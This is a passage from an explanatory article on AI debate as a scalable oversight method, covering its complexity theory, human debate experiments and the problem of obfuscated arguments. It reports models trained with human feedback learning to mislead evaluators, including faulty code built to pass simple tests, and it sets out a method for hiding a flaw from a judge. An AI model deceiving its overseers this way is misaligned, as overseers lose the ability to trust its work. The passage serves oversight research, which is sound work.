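# Can AI debate with human judges reliably establish what is true?

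## What is a debate protocol, and what would it mean for one to establish the truth?

AI debate is a proposed way to supervise AI systems whose work people cannot fully check. Two AI systems argue about a claim in front of a human judge, who decides the winner, and the developer trains both systems to win. A debate protocol is the set of rules that determine who speaks when, what the judge examines, and what reward each side gets for winning. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate at OpenAI in *AI safety via debate* (2018). It is part of scalable oversight, a field that seeks ways for a weaker supervisor to give accurate feedback to a stronger system. Researchers also use the word "debate" for methods in which several models discuss a question and then vote. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) distinguishes those methods from debate before a judge.

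### Work that people cannot check

At one company, AI-written code has already outgrown human checking. Programmers submit changes as pull requests, which a colleague normally reads before they are added to the code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a company that had set out to double its output with AI. Between January 2024 and April 2026, the share of pull requests that the company labelled as AI-authored rose from near zero to about 90%. The load on each human reviewer doubled, and a growing share of the remaining human reviews were approvals without comment. Developers did not have to undo changes more often than before, so the study provides no evidence that the code got worse, but fewer people were reading it closely enough to tell.

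A developer who cannot check an AI system's work might reward whatever looks right. In *Writeup*, a report on experiments at OpenAI in 2019, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues give the example of a physicist who is paid according to how good their answers look to a layperson. The physicist has little reason to be careful or correct, and an AI system with superhuman knowledge of physics would face the same incentive.

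Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured the effect in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained small models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the standard method of training a model to produce outputs that people rate highly. They then gave people three minutes to judge an answer about a long text, or ten minutes to judge a program. Training raised human approval but barely changed correctness. People accepted wrong outputs more often than before, by 24 percentage points on the reading questions and 18 on the programs. Among other things, the model had learned to write faulty code that passed the few simple tests an evaluator was likely to try.

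Rewarding persuasion outright does more damage. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) had small models play the prosecutor in historical trials from London's Old Bailey, with a fixed list of evidence. They rewarded the models only for raising an AI juror's belief in guilt. When the juror started out sceptical, the models went from about one invented claim per trial to more than six. These trials had no defence counsel, whereas debate adds a second, equally capable system that gains by exposing invented claims.

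### A debate about a code change

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the method with a pull request too large for a person to read. One debater, Alice, wrote it and claims it is correct. The other, Bob, reviews it for faults.

Bob says that one function returns the wrong value on a certain input. Alice traces the function on that input, step by step, to show that the value is right. Bob disputes one step of the trace, a call to a library (ready-made code that the program relies on), and says that the library function does not do what Alice says it does. Alice cites the library's documentation. Bob answers that the production system runs a different version from the one the documentation describes. The human judge, who has not read the pull request and may not understand most of it, then looks up the version number and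 rules.

This is a recursive debate. At each stage a debater splits a claim into sub-claims, one of the two debaters picks a sub-claim to dispute, and the process repeats with that sub-claim. It stops at a leaf, a sub-claim small enough for a person to judge directly, which in this case is the match between the documentation and the installed version. The debaters also need an agreed rule for getting from the sub-claims back to the claim, which theorists call the aggregator. For a piece of code, the natural aggregator is that every sub-claim must hold, since one wrong step spoils the result. Other subjects need a looser rule. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a statistical assumption that counts as justified if a majority of the published papers in the field support it. Each paper is then a sub-claim, and the aggregator is a majority vote.

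The width of an argument, q, is the number of sub-claims at each split, and its depth, d, is the number of splits between the original claim and a leaf. A complete argument has q<sup>d</sup> leaves. With a width of ten and a depth of four, it has 10,000 leaves, and the judge looks at one of them.

One leaf can be enough because Bob chooses which one the judge checks. Suppose the aggregator is "all must hold" and the pull request is faulty. Then at least one of Alice's sub-claims is false, and Bob picks it. She has to support it with further sub-claims, at least one of which is also false, and Bob picks that. After four choices, he has led the judge to a false leaf. If the pull request is instead correct and Alice has split every claim honestly, all her sub-claims are true, and every path Bob could choose ends at a true leaf. A judge who checked one leaf at random would have a 1 in 10,000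 chance of finding a solitary error. Bob does better than chance because he has a reason to find the error and, the argument assumes, the ability to find it. That assumption can fail in an obfuscated argument, where both debaters may know that there is a flaw but neither can locate it.

The two halves of this reasoning correspond to two properties that theorists try to prove. Completeness means that an honest debater defending a true claim can win whatever the opponent does. Soundness means that an opponent can beat a debater who defends a false claim. Both describe what a debater *can* do. If Alice's code works but she defends it with the documentation for the wrong version, she may lose, because completeness guarantees only that a better defence was available to her. The verdict will then be wrong about the code, even though the judge read the version number correctly.

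### Three standards of success

A claim that debate "finds the truth" could mean any of three things, and evidence for one is often poor evidence for the others.

The weakest guarantee is that an honest winning strategy exists, which completeness provides. Completeness alone does not rule out dishonest strategies that also win, and if Alice can win with either a true or a false answer, the rewards give her no reason to prefer the true one.

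A stronger standard concerns the game's equilibria, which are pairs of strategies where neither debater gains by changing strategy alone. Ideally, training would end at such a pair. Brown-Cohen and colleagues say that a protocol succeeds if every equilibrium leads the first debater, Alice, to answer almost all questions correctly. Soundness matters here as much as completeness, because Alice has to expect a false answer to lose. The word "almost" matters because their guarantee against false claims holds on average over many questions, whereas Li and colleagues prove theirs for each question separately.

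A user of such a system wants more than either of these: real AI systems that give correct answers after real training, with real people judging. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) sets out what a developer would have to show in order to rely on debate training for an AI research agent. The developer would have to show that training reached an approximate equilibrium and that the system is mostly right at such an equilibrium. The argument also assumes that human judgments reward correct answers reliably enough on the questions people actually get. None of these follows from the others. For instance, a model might avoid trying certain winning moves, so that training never reinforces them and never reaches the equilibrium. Irving and colleagues had already described another way for training to go wrong, in which both debaters become honest, forget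 how to expose lies for lack of practice, and then one goes back to lying and wins for a while. In May 2025 Buhl and colleagues did not think a strong safety argument of this kind was yet possible.

How often a debate's verdicts must be right depends on what the debate is for. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (2025) distinguishes a training method that makes honesty the best strategy from a check that catches a model's falsehoods at the time of use. The original proposal uses debate as a training method, and the trained system can then answer questions without debating. Training can tolerate some wrong verdicts as long as honesty is the better strategy overall. But someone using a debate to decide whether a particular pull request is safe needs that verdict to be right.

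### What "true" means in the theorems

The theorems model the human judge as a human-judgment oracle, a box that answers yes or no to any leaf question. They define the correct answer to the original question as whatever follows from the oracle's answers, so truth is not defined independently of the judge. The debaters have black-box access to the oracle, meaning they can ask it questions without knowing how it reaches its answers.

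*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, an overview of this line of theory, gives an example that shows how broad the definition is. A researcher wants to know whether caffeine helps college students learn, and writes a plan: collect the studies, discard those with clear methodological flaws, and combine the rest statistically. Whether a flaw is "clear" is a matter of human judgment, so a full check would require asking a person about every study. The protocol is meant to give the AI the same incentives it would have if someone did all that checking, with a small fraction of the work. If that person would have accepted a flawed study, the study counts as good under the theorem.

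So an error at the leaves passes upwards. If the judge in the code example checks the test server by mistake and reads the wrong version, Bob loses even though he was right about the production system, and the faulty change goes through. This doesn't contradict any theorem, because the theorems count the oracle's answer as correct. In a discussion of *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), which summarises their protocol for a general audience, Irving described debate as a faster way of evaluating a very large computation built out of human judgments. We can then ask whether the full computation would give a safe result despite the errors people would make in it, and whether debate training reproduces that computation. Systematic human bias can corrupt the full computation, however well training reproduces it.

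*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) accounts for the judge's mistakes mathematically in the case of a person questioning a single model. Its guarantees depend on how often a check passes a false claim and how often the person carries out the check incorrectly, and someone still has to supply both rates for each use. The talk *Empirical Progress on Debate* proposes a more modest aim than truth, which is that oversight should reach the conclusion a sufficiently dedicated and thoughtful person would reach. That conclusion would be the true one for a question about a version number, but it may not be for a contested judgment about the quality of a study.

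### The hypothesis of 2018

Irving and colleagues based their case for the usefulness of debate on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They wrote that whether this holds in any particular setting is an empirical question. They also proved that, with perfect play, debate lets a judge with limited computing power settle a very large class of problems known as PSPACE, but they offered this theorem as an analogy, not as proof that people could do the same.

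Their one experiment used images of handwritten digits. The judge was a small neural network that saw only six pixels of each image. When the pixels were picked at random, the judge named the right digit 59.4% of the time. When two debaters took turns revealing pixels, one arguing for the true digit and the other for a false one, accuracy rose to 88.9%. In that version the liar had to name the false digit at the start. When the liar could switch digits during the game, accuracy was 74.4%. Lying was harder than telling the truth in this game, especially when the liar had to commit to one digit. But the debaters could not misreport a pixel and the judge was a machine, so we can learn little from this result about how people judge arguments made in words.

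"Harder" also has more than one sense. In the complexity theory it refers to computing effort, and *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* reports protocols in which refuting a lie provably takes less of it than telling one, as long as the work breaks down into steps a person can judge. This measure leaves out the tactics a liar can use on people. In the early free-form debates that Barnes and colleagues ran on physics puzzles, dishonest debaters dodged questions, pretended not to understand them and steered the discussion away from their weak points. The method was unreliable even with able judges who spent about an hour on it.

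Testing the hypothesis with people requires a baseline to compare debate with, usually consultancy. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) introduced it in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* as a worst-case version of RLHF. The judge talks to a single expert, whom the experimenters have assigned to argue for the right or wrong answer with equal probability. If judges do better with debate, the gain comes from having an opponent. The comparison is a fair test of what the opponent adds, but consultancy is a weak baseline, since an ordinary AI assistant may well be right more than half the time. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* therefore also compares debate with a condition in which the judge sees the answer but no argument.

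A protocol can beat a comparison condition without being reliable. Barnes and colleagues wanted judges to pick the correct answer more than 90% of the time, with at most ten minutes to read and decide. They also wanted dishonest answers to be at a disadvantage that all participants could feel. A protocol that raised judges' accuracy from 60% under consultancy to 70% would pass the comparison, but judges would still choose a false answer in three cases out of ten.

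## Why can a limited judge settle hard questions when the debaters are unlimited?

The board game Go illustrates the idea. If AlphaZero, a program that plays far better than people, recommends a move, a novice cannot tell whether the move is good. But a second copy of AlphaZero can play a countermove, and the two copies can continue until the game ends. The novice then only needs to check that the moves were legal and count the score. Irving and colleagues point out that the best move depends on the whole tree of possible games, which nobody could review, but one game between strong players is evidence about the whole tree. If the players are perfect, the evidence is conclusive, because whoever wins was already in a winning position. The researchers' 2018 theorem extends this reasoning from Go to a large class of problems.

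### P, NP and PSPACE

Complexity theory classifies problems by how fast the time or memory needed to solve them grows as the problems get longer. A computer works in polynomial time if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's length, such as the square or the cube. Theorists use such a computer to model a judge with limited time and ability.

P is the class of yes-or-no questions that this computer can answer alone. NP is the class of questions where a "yes" has a solution that the computer can check. For example, a salesman may want to know whether he can visit 50 cities by driving less than 5,000 kilometres. Finding a route may take a very long search, but anyone given the route can add up the distances. PSPACE is the class of questions that a computer can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it runs. It includes the question of who wins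 a turn-limited game of Go under perfect play. It also includes the outcome of a physical process after an exponential number of steps, if its state at any one time has a short description.

PSPACE contains NP, and NP contains P. Most theorists believe that all three differ, but nobody has proved it. Whether P equals NP was still open in late November 2026, according to The News International's *AI and P vs NP problem* (2026). A few days earlier, Aaronson's *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had each proved VP≠VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P≠NP that researchers had treated as a warm-up for it since the late 1970s. If P equaled PSPACE, the judge in this model could solve every problem in PSPACE alone, and the debaters would add nothing.

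Irving and colleagues replaced the human judge with a polynomial-time algorithm and gave the debaters unlimited computing power. They proved that for every problem in PSPACE there is a judge of this kind, and a debate with polynomially many statements, such that optimal play leads to the right answer. As far as anyone knows, the judge's reach grows with the number of statements:

| Statements before the verdict | What the judge can settle | Class | Comparable training method |
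|---|---|---|---|
| None | Questions the judge can answer alone | P | Supervised learning, where a model imitates given answers |
| One | "There is an x that passes the judge's check" | NP | Reinforcement learning, where a model earns reward for answers the judge approves |
| Two | "There is an x that passes the check whatever y the opponent gives" | Σ<sub>2</sub>P, one level above NP | Games of two moves |
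| Polynomially many | "There is an x such that for every y there is a z such that…" | PSPACE | Games of variable length |

RLHF belongs in the row for one statement. The model may find answers that no person could have found, but a person has to be able to check them without help.

### A debate over three variables

A small formula shows why the theorem holds. Let x, y and z each be either true or false, and take this claim:

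> There is an x such that for every y there is a z for which (1) at least one of x and y is true, and (2) y and z differ.

Alice defends the claim and Bob attacks it. Alice chooses x and z because the claim says that suitable values for them exist, and Bob chooses y because the claim must hold for every y. They move in the order of the formula. Alice sets x to true, Bob sets y to false, and Alice sets z to true. The judge checks the finished assignment against the two conditions, finds that both hold, and declares Alice the winner. If Bob had set y to true, Alice would have set z to false and still won. She could have lost only by setting x to false, which would have let Bob break condition 1 by setting y to false, or by giving z the same value as y, which breaks condition 2.

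The claim becomes false if we change its order to say that there are an x and a z such that, for every y, the same two conditions hold. Alice must now choose z before Bob chooses y, so Bob can give y the same value as z and break condition 2. The judge does the same check as before.

The reasoning works for a formula of any length. If the claim is true when Alice moves, at least one of her options keeps it true. If it is true when Bob moves, all of his options keep it true. So Alice can keep a true claim true until the last variable has a value, and the judge's check then succeeds. If the claim is false, the roles reverse and Bob can keep it false to the end. The protocol therefore has both completeness and soundness. The judge checks only one assignment, even though a formula with 100 variables has 2<sup>100</sup> of them, roughly a 1 followed by 30 zeros.

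Formulas like this cover all of PSPACE because any computation with a small memory can be turned into one. The computation may run for an exponential number of steps, too many for a judge to review. But Alice can state what the memory contained halfway through the run, and Bob can choose which half to dispute. They then repeat the process on that half, which gives the same alternation as before: there is a midpoint such that, for each half, there is another midpoint, and so on. After 100 exchanges, they have narrowed a dispute over 2<sup>100</sup> steps to a single step, which the judge can check.

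Irving and colleagues apply the same halving to counting prime numbers. Suppose Alice claims that there are seven primes below 16, when in fact there are six (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13). She has to divide her total between the two halves of the range, and says there are four primes from 0 to 7 and three from 8 to 15. Bob disputes the upper half. Alice says that it has one prime from 8 to 11 and two from 12 to 15, and Bob disputes the range from 12 to 15. She then claims one prime in the pair 12 and 13 and another in the pair 14 and 15. Bob disputes the second pair, and Alice has to say which number is prime, so she says 15. The judge, who has so far only checked additions, sees that 15 is 3 × 5. Because Alice's total was false, at least one half had to have a false count at every split, and Bob disputed that half each time.

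This technique is limited even in theory because it works only when each step of a process determines the next. In a simulation with random noise, Alice could choose the noise so that every step looks plausible but the final outcome is extremely improbable. Bob would then have no false step to point to. Irving and colleagues left open how to design a natural debate about such simulations.

The mathematics is much older than AI debate. Chandra, Kozen and Stockmeyer (1981) studied an imaginary computer in *Alternation* that can split into copies of itself, which follow different paths and report back. At an "existential" branch the computer accepts if at least one copy accepts, and at a "universal" branch it accepts only if all of them do. They proved that this machine can solve in polynomial time exactly what an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial space. They also noted that questions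 about winning strategies in games have this structure. In a debate, Alice's moves are the existential branches and Bob's are the universal ones. The machine explores every branch, but two perfect debaters need to play out only one path.

Given this older result, the 2018 proof takes only a few lines. Irving and colleagues added the proposal to train AI systems to debate before a human judge. But their theorem allows a different judge for each problem, designed for that problem and free of mistakes. Nobody can design a human judge for each problem, so debates in ordinary language need a separate argument.

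### From formulas to arguments in words

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, set out an argument for why a limited judge can settle hard questions in the discussion of Abram Demski's post *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*. Factored cognition is the hypothesis that people can answer hard questions by breaking them into small pieces. In Shah's strong version, a person can break down any question without help and combine the answers correctly. Debate needs only a weak version, because the debaters find the breakdown. For every question with a correct answer, there must be some tree of sub-claims in which a person can verify each claim at the bottom, and can verify each larger claim assuming the sub-claims under it are true. The person must also never accept a wrong conclusion from true sub-claims.

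The argument is an induction on the depth of the tree. A true claim of depth zero is a leaf, and the judge accepts it. Suppose an honest debater can defend every true claim up to some depth, and consider a true claim one level deeper. She lays out the true sub-claims under it. If her opponent disputes none of them, the judge accepts the conclusion. If her opponent disputes one, she has to defend a true claim with a shallower tree, which we have assumed she can do. So the honest debater wins at any depth. No strategy does better than always winning, so honesty is an equilibrium strategy for the player who goes first. If both players answer at the same time, honesty gives each of them at least an even chance of winning, which is the most either can guarantee in a symmetric zero-sum game.

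This establishes completeness. Soundness requires that the judge never accept a wrong conclusion from true sub-claims. Suppose the judge in the code example believes that a program works whenever each of its functions works. Alice could then defend a faulty program whose functions are all correct but interact badly. Every sub-claim she makes is true, so Bob has nothing to dispute. If the judge does meet the condition, every false conclusion has a false sub-claim under it, so Bob can keep disputing false sub-claims until he reaches a leaf.

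The induction also assumes that Bob must dispute one of Alice's sub-claims or concede, and Demski pointed out that he might do neither. In his example, one player argues in simple steps that 2 + 2 = 4. The other offers a separate argument that 2 + 2 = 5 and, without identifying a wrong step, says that his opponent's argument must contain an error somewhere, perhaps deep in a tree too big to search. If the debate moves to his argument, he can keep splitting it indefinitely and never reach the contradiction. Demski accepted the induction for debates whose rules force the second player to debate the first player's argument. Shah suggested exploring both arguments in parallel instead, which takes twice as much work.

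Some truths can't be supported by any available argument. Demski asks us to suppose that Plato ate fish for lunch two days before he met Socrates, and that no surviving evidence could show it. An honest debater who said "fish" would have no argument to offer. Shah replied that the correct answer, in the sense that matters here, is that the available information does not settle the question. The debater can defend this answer by challenging the opponent to do better. Irving and colleagues likewise want judges to reward admissions of ignorance, but only when the debater can successfully argue that ignorance is justified, because otherwise saying "nobody knows" would win every debate.

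### Defeaters, and debates that never end

In his own case for debate, *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*, Demski assumes that every bad argument has a defeater, which is an explanation of what is wrong with it that the judge would understand. He does not need a tree for every correct answer. Because a defeater can itself be misleading, he also assumes that every bad defeater has a defeater. The reason to believe this is that it is hard to say what would make an argument bad if no one could ever explain the problem to us.

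Demski's assumption is weaker than Shah's and gives a weaker result. The PSPACE result needs a judge who accepts a debater's claims about enormous computations because the other debater has not challenged them. Demski's judge weighs each statement on its merits and so can confirm only answers whose supporting argument is small enough to follow in full, which corresponds to NP. Later rounds of the debate don't widen the range of questions the judge can settle, but they do correct the judge's errors. Demski imagines a judge who approves any travelling salesman's route that the AI calls "democratic" or "peaceful", without checking its length. A single AI would learn to use those words, but a second AI could point out that the route is too long.

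Shah first argued that the defeater assumption implies weak factored cognition if debaters can find defeaters. He later conceded that this does not seem to follow, because there might be no good argument for the right answer even if we could rebut every bad argument for a wrong one.

Both approaches need the debate to end. A debate about a formula ends when the variables run out, but people can keep arguing in words for as long as they like. If every statement has a convincing reply, including the honest ones, whoever speaks last wins. Shah argued that no scoring rule based on the judge's opinions could make honesty the only equilibrium in that case, because nothing in the game would distinguish honest statements from dishonest ones. Honesty has an advantage only if some honest arguments have no convincing rebuttal and the debate is long enough to reach them, so it is not enough to assume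 that bad arguments have convincing rebuttals.

Demski had tried to solve this problem by changing the rewards. A player would gain one point for defeating a statement and lose two for having a statement defeated, so that a beaten player would concede instead of arguing on to get the last word. Shah noticed that these rewards could also protect a liar, because the second player might leave a false claim unchallenged for fear of losing two points to a misleading reply. Demski conceded that he had not given much of an argument for his scoring rule. He fell back on the weaker idea that convincing replies to honest statements may always exist but be harder to find. This is a hypothesis about what debaters learn in training, not about the equilibria of the game.

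A time limit guarantees that the debate ends, but it makes the induction harder to apply. The induction would then require every question to have a verifiable tree no deeper than the limit, which Shah presumes is false. Irving and colleagues suggest that a debater could argue for ignorance here too. If Alice says a game will take more than 100 moves to resolve, she can prove it by holding out for 100 moves while Bob tries to win quickly.

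The judge also has to decide what to make of claims that nobody has challenged. Paul Christiano, one of the inventors of debate, proposed a rule for this in reply to Demski's (2020) *How should AI debate be judged?* If no rounds remain, the judge makes a best guess. If N + 1 rounds remain and nobody challenges anything, the judge assumes that each debater could have defended every statement in a debate of N rounds. This assumption is weak in a short debate, so the judge should be less sure. If the premises merely look plausible, the judge should conclude "I suspect so" rather than "definitely". Christiano said that how much a judge can infer from an answer that would survive N rounds was "basically the open research question".

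Demski saw another problem if debaters know when the debate will end. In the last round, they can make claims that no one will have time to criticise, and in the round before, claims that no single reply could refute. He suggested ending the debate at a random point, so that debaters always expect the same amount of further scrutiny.

### How much the judge has to read

Even a debate that ends may be far too long to read. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) calculates how little of it the judge needs to read. The paper defines the debate query complexity of a yes-or-no question as the smallest number of bits the judge must read in any protocol where the honest debater can always force the correct verdict. The count covers bits of both the transcript and the input (the data the question is about). The judge can choose each bit after seeing the previous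 ones, and the transcript can be as long as the debaters like.

Their main theorem is that, for an input of n bits, a judge who reads at most a constant multiple of log n bits can settle exactly the questions in PSPACE/poly. This class is PSPACE plus a fixed sheet of advice for each input length, which may be polynomially long. So if a debate of polynomial length with a polynomial-time judge can settle a question, some debate can settle it with the judge reading only a logarithmic number of bits.

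The proof uses a technique called cross-examination. Suppose the judge would normally reach a verdict through a computation of m elementary steps, each with two inputs and one output. Alice does this computation for the judge and writes down every output. Bob then either accepts the result or points to one step whose output does not follow from its inputs. The judge reads Bob's pointer, which takes log<sub>2</sub> m bits, and then the output and two inputs of that step, which take three more, for a total of log<sub>2</sub> m + 3 bits.

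A judge cannot do much better. A judge who reads k bits can look in fewer than 2<sup>k</sup> different places across all the paths the reading might take. So if the answer depends on all n bits of the input, the judge must read at least about log<sub>2</sub> n bits. Letting the judge make random choices, with an error rate of up to one in three, lowers this minimum by at most three bits.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues say that the judge reads around 20 bits of a one-million-bit input, however hard the problem is, but that figure is the minimum, since log<sub>2</sub> of a million is about 20. By their formula, a judge whose computation takes n<sup>2</sup> steps, where n is the input length, would still read only about 43 bits. Proving that some problem in NP needs even slightly more than the minimum would be a major result. If such a problem had a debate query complexity (the number of bits the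 judge must read) of log<sub>2</sub> n + 6, any circuit that solved it would need at least 8n logic gates. As of February 2026, the best proven bound of this type for an explicit problem was about 5n.

We can't convert these counts directly into hours of human work, because reading one bit of a pointer is much easier than deciding whether a study has a clear methodological flaw. Cross-examination also requires Alice to write out the judge's computation step by step, so she has to know the judge's algorithm. Debaters with only black-box access to a person cannot do this. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list both opaque judges and protocols that consult human values as open problems.

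### Finding the flaw

The results in this section all rely on an honest debater who can find any flaw. In the debate about primes below 16, Bob knew which half to dispute because he could count the primes in each half himself. For all numbers up to 200 bits long, the fastest counting method that Irving and colleagues cite would take roughly 2<sup>100</sup> steps, and Bob would need a count like that just to make his first move. If Alice could count the primes and Bob could not, she could put her whole error into one half at every split, and Bob would have to guess the right half 200 times in a row.

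For this reason, Irving and colleagues want debaters of roughly equal strength, which a developer can arrange by using the same model for both. But two equally strong debaters may both be unable to count the primes. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open how much a judge must read when the debaters' computing power is limited.

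## How can a false argument survive when nobody can find its flaw?

In the second half of 2019, Beth Barnes, Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI tried debate with people in place of AI systems. One expert honestly defended the correct answer to a question, another defended a clearly worse answer by any means the rules allowed, and a judge who did not know the answer picked the winner.

*Debate update*, a December 2020 report by Barnes and Christiano, describes debates on questions from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short problems that need little mathematics but are easy to get wrong. In one, a floating ice cube with a large air bubble inside it melts, and the reader has to work out what happens to the water level. (It stays the same, because floating ice displaces its own weight of water and melts into that much water.) To screen out careless judges, Barnes and Christiano accepted only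 people who got five out of five critical-reasoning questions right. Judges also had to have got at least one easy physics question wrong, so that the debate problems would be hard for them.

### One repair after another

Barnes and colleagues ran debates until a dishonest debater found a trick that worked. They then described the trick as exactly as they could, changed the rules to block it, and started again.

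The earliest trick was to evade questions. In a debate about an iceberg, one debater asked whether the water level would still stay the same if the density of the ice varied. The opponent understood the question but stalled by asking what "varying" meant, then asked a new question. The researchers responded by giving debates a fixed structure. In each round, both debaters made an argument of two to four short claims and objected to claims in the other's argument. One disputed objection became the subject of the next round, and whoever won the last round won the debate. But a dishonest debater could now keep steering the debate back to the same question so that it never reached a leaf. Under later rules, debaters lost a small part of their score when they chose the next subject.

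A dishonest debater could also break a problem down in a misleading way and make only true claims about the pieces, leaving the opponent no false claim to dispute. The researchers therefore required both sides to build a positive case. They later added a question to every round about which answer was better, given the claims just made. Either side could dispute this question.

Ambiguity was harder to deal with. One dishonest debater argued that when air escapes from an iceberg, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement increases, so the water spills over. If "the iceberg" means only the ice, its displacement does increase, but the water need not spill over. If it means the ice and the air together, an increase would make the water spill over, but the displacement doesn't increase. The dishonest debater used whichever meaning suited the step under attack, and the character limit left the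 honest debater too little room to explain the switch to a judge who was new to the subject.

The repair was cross-examination, which here means questioning an earlier copy of the opponent. (The proof about how few bits a judge must read uses the same name for a different technique.) The copy knows only what the opponent knew when making the statement, so it cannot choose a definition to protect whichever step is attacked later. The honest debater can then attack the step that the definition makes false or, if copies give different definitions, show the judge the contradiction. Nobody can copy a person, so the researchers let debaters replay a debate from the point where an unexpected answer mattered. They also proposed having a teammate who had seen only the earlier part of the debate answer the question. Cross-examination seemed to help in several practical cases. In theory, it extends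 what debate can decide from PSPACE to NEXP when the debaters have unlimited computing power. NEXP includes questions whose solutions are exponentially long.

Debaters also needed a way to state probabilities. Suppose the honest answer is that a claim has a 98% chance of being true, and the dishonest debater says 99.99%. Such claims turn out true 98% of the time, and each time the exaggerated figure will look better. Barnes and Christiano therefore replaced the reward for winning with a scoring rule under which a debater does best, on average, by giving the honest probability.

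### The failure that remained

Barnes was playing both sides of a debate about how far water squirts from two pipes. She believed that, without friction, it had to squirt equally far from both, because otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine. But as the dishonest debater, she could use Bernoulli's principle, that pressure is lower where a fluid flows faster, to argue that one pipe had higher pressure and so squirted water farther. As the honest debater, she was fairly sure this argument was wrong, but she could not say which step failed. Under the rules, an argument that the opponent could not fault counted as correct.

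By the end of 2020, Barnes and Christiano could build arguments like this, which they called obfuscated arguments, for all the physics questions they had been studying. They had found no way to fix the problem. Cross-examination doesn't help, because the dishonest debater doesn't know where the flaw is either.

### A number with no visible factors

Brown-Cohen and colleagues explain the problem with an example about prime numbers, taken from Barnes's work. To illustrate it with a small number, suppose Alice claims that 8,051 is prime. Bob can quickly show that it is not. If an odd number n is prime, dividing 2<sup>n−1</sup> by n leaves a remainder of 1. For 8,051 the remainder is 2,274, so 8,051 must have smaller factors, although the calculation does not reveal them. The Miller-Rabin test refines this check and works quickly even on enormous numbers.

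Alice then offers an argument for her false claim. A number that is not prime has a factor no greater than its square root, which is just under 90 in this case. So she splits the numbers from 2 to 89 into four intervals and makes one claim about each:

| Alice's sub-claim | Truth |
|---|---|
| No factor from 2 to 23 | True |
| No factor from 24 to 45 | True |
| No factor from 46 to 67 | True |
| No factor from 68 to 89 | False, since 83 × 97 = 8,051 |

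If Bob disputes the last interval, Alice has to split it again, and he can continue until the judge divides 8,051 by 83 and sees that there is no remainder. If he disputes any other interval, he loses because all the claims about its parts are true.

With a number this small, Bob can try every division. If Alice makes the same argument about the product of two secret primes, each about 300 digits long, the fast test still shows that the number has factors, so both debaters know she is wrong. But picking the false interval at every split would require Bob to find a factor, and nobody knows a fast way to do that. If he guesses among q equally likely intervals, his chance of being right is 1/q at each split and 1/q<sup>d</sup> after d splits. With two intervals per split, he would need about 1,000 correct guesses in a row. Alice could draw the intervals without knowing where the factor was.

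Nobody has proved that factoring is hard. According to Cook's *New RSA number factored*, the largest number factored from a well-known series of challenges has 862 bits. His estimates imply that a 2,048-bit number, the size in this example, would take more than eight billion times as much work. Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced in December that they had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, but did not say which methods were affected. A fast way to factor would let Bob win this debate, but Alice could still use the same strategy on any other problem where debaters can tell that a solution exists without being able to find it.

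### What the judge sees

In an interview with the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, Irving recalled that a liar in this position can answer an opponent who suspects a flaw by saying that if the opponent knew there was a flaw, they would be able to point it out. The judge has good reason to accept this when the debaters are very good at finding flaws. Suppose the judge initially thinks Alice's argument is equally likely to be sound or flawed, and that Bob would find a flaw 99% of the time if there was one. If Bob finds nothing, the judge should become 99% confident that the argument is sound. But if Bob would find a flaw only 1% of the time, the judge's confidence should rise to just over 50%. The judge cannot easily tell which case applies, because that depends on how well the debaters can search an argument the judge doesn't understand.

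If the judge instead distrusted every long argument that a single error would ruin, a dishonest Bob could defeat a true argument by saying that it probably contains an error somewhere, without finding one. Honest arguments can also be long and fragile. One that Barnes and Christiano wrote out for a physics problem had around 30 claims with less than half of it expanded. To decide for the honest side at a leaf (where the debate ends), the judge often had to be at least 99% confident, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably unreasonable. Even 99% confidence might not be enough, because if an argument needs 100 independent claims to be true and each has a 99% chance, there is only a 37% chance that they all are.

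So if the judge trusts unrefuted arguments, the protocol loses soundness, and if the judge distrusts them, it loses completeness. A more perceptive judge would not necessarily do better, because honest and obfuscated arguments look nearly the same. In both cases, one debater says the argument is good and the other says it has a flaw somewhere. Every step the judge checks in an honest argument is correct, but so is almost every step in an obfuscated one. The judge could tell them apart by checking enough steps, but debate was meant to avoid that work.

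Barnes and Christiano did not think the primes example would defeat debate in practice. Bob can present his own argument, a calculation and a proof that the test works. Alice can reply that one of his steps must be wrong, although she can't say which, so the two sides seem to be in the same position. But Bob might persuade the judge that checking his proof is far easier than factoring, so failing to find an error in it is much stronger evidence that it is correct. The physics arguments worried them because they lacked any such difference. An expert might find one suspicious but be unable to explain why to the judge, if the suspicion comes from having solved many similar problems.

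A third option is for the judge to declare no winner. Anthropic proposed in 2023 that a debate should end undecided if neither side makes a complete and convincing case, and Michael and colleagues suggest a similar fallback, where a side wins only if it gives positive proof. This protects the judge from false confidence, but the judge can no longer infer that a claim is true because a capable opponent cannot refute it, and that inference is what makes debate so powerful in theory. A dishonest debater who would otherwise lose can also force a draw.

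### A recipe for hiding a flaw

Barnes and Christiano also described a general method for building obfuscated arguments, which is easiest to see in formal logic. Let F be the false claim that Alice wants to defend. She picks a statement A that has an even chance of being true, as far as either debater can tell, and makes two claims:

1. A is true.
2. If A is true, then F is true.

Exactly one of these claims is false. If A is false, claim 1 is false and claim 2 is true, because logicians count "if A, then F" as true whenever A is false. If A is true, claim 2 is false, because F is false. Bob knows that one of the claims is false but has to guess which.

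If he disputes claim 1, Alice picks another uncertain statement, B, and defends A with two more claims:

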